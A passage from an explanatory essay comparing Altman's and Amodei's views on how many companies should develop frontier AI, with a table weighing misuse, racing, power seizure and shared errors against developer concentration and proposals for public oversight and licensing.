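Altman's warning about one dominant company suits OpenAI, which has fallen to second place behind Anthropic in revenue. His pluralism also requires only a handful of rivals, which is roughly what the industry has now. OpenAI released two open-weight models in 2025 but keeps its best models closed. Raj Shamani, who interviewed Altman on the podcast *Figuring Out* in November, pointed out that Altman owns no shares in OpenAI. That weakens the suspicion of a personal financial motive, though he still runs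 the company.

Anthropic's position on open-weight models also serves its commercial interests. In July, 32 companies and organisations, including OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia, signed a letter asking the US government not to restrict these models. Google added its support, leaving Anthropic as the only major American frontier developer not to back the letter. Anthropic argues that more capable models need stronger safeguards, but it has never released an open-weight model, and restrictions would hurt its cheapest competitors. Amodei has nonetheless said that he is deeply uncomfortable with a few companies making these decisions, according to Thoughtworks' *Is AI governance even the right conversation?*, and the slowdown he proposed in September would limit Anthropic's own products. The letter's signatories have commercial interests too, since Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs an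 open model and Microsoft rents out the servers.

None of this shows that either Altman or Amodei is insincere or wrong. They also disagree less than they appear to. The Daily Beast's *AI Boss Makes Terrifying Proclamation* reported that Altman told Politico the world should "accept some bad things happening" in return for wide access to AI, but that he would not accept "really catastrophic risk". Amodei wants limits to prevent catastrophes. They disagree about how close the catastrophes are and who should decide.

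### Which danger matters most, and who can overrule the few?

| Danger | Probable effect of having fewer developers | What could change that |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse by criminals or terrorists | Safer | Developers elsewhere publish their weights |
| Careless racing | Safer if the leaders combine | Two evenly matched leaders remain |
| Seizure of power | More dangerous | Independent bodies can stop the few |
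| Loss of a supplier | More dangerous | Customers have a tested fallback |
| Errors that many models share | Slightly more dangerous | People check important decisions by other means |

People who mainly fear an engineered pandemic will probably want few developers, while those who mainly fear a coup will want many. Accountability matters to both. Three developers that answered to courts, legislators and independent inspectors would be much harder to use in a coup than three that answered only to a president, and easier to trust with a dangerous biological model.

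As long as the US government reviews models mostly in secret, reducing the number of developers would give more power to officials and executives whom the public can hardly check. Creating public checks first would be safer, because a government could merge companies later but would find it very hard to take power back from a single project.

Governments could also limit some activities to fewer organizations than others. They could license a few companies to train the most dangerous models, give several independent bodies the right to inspect them, and let anyone download older models that have passed safety tests.
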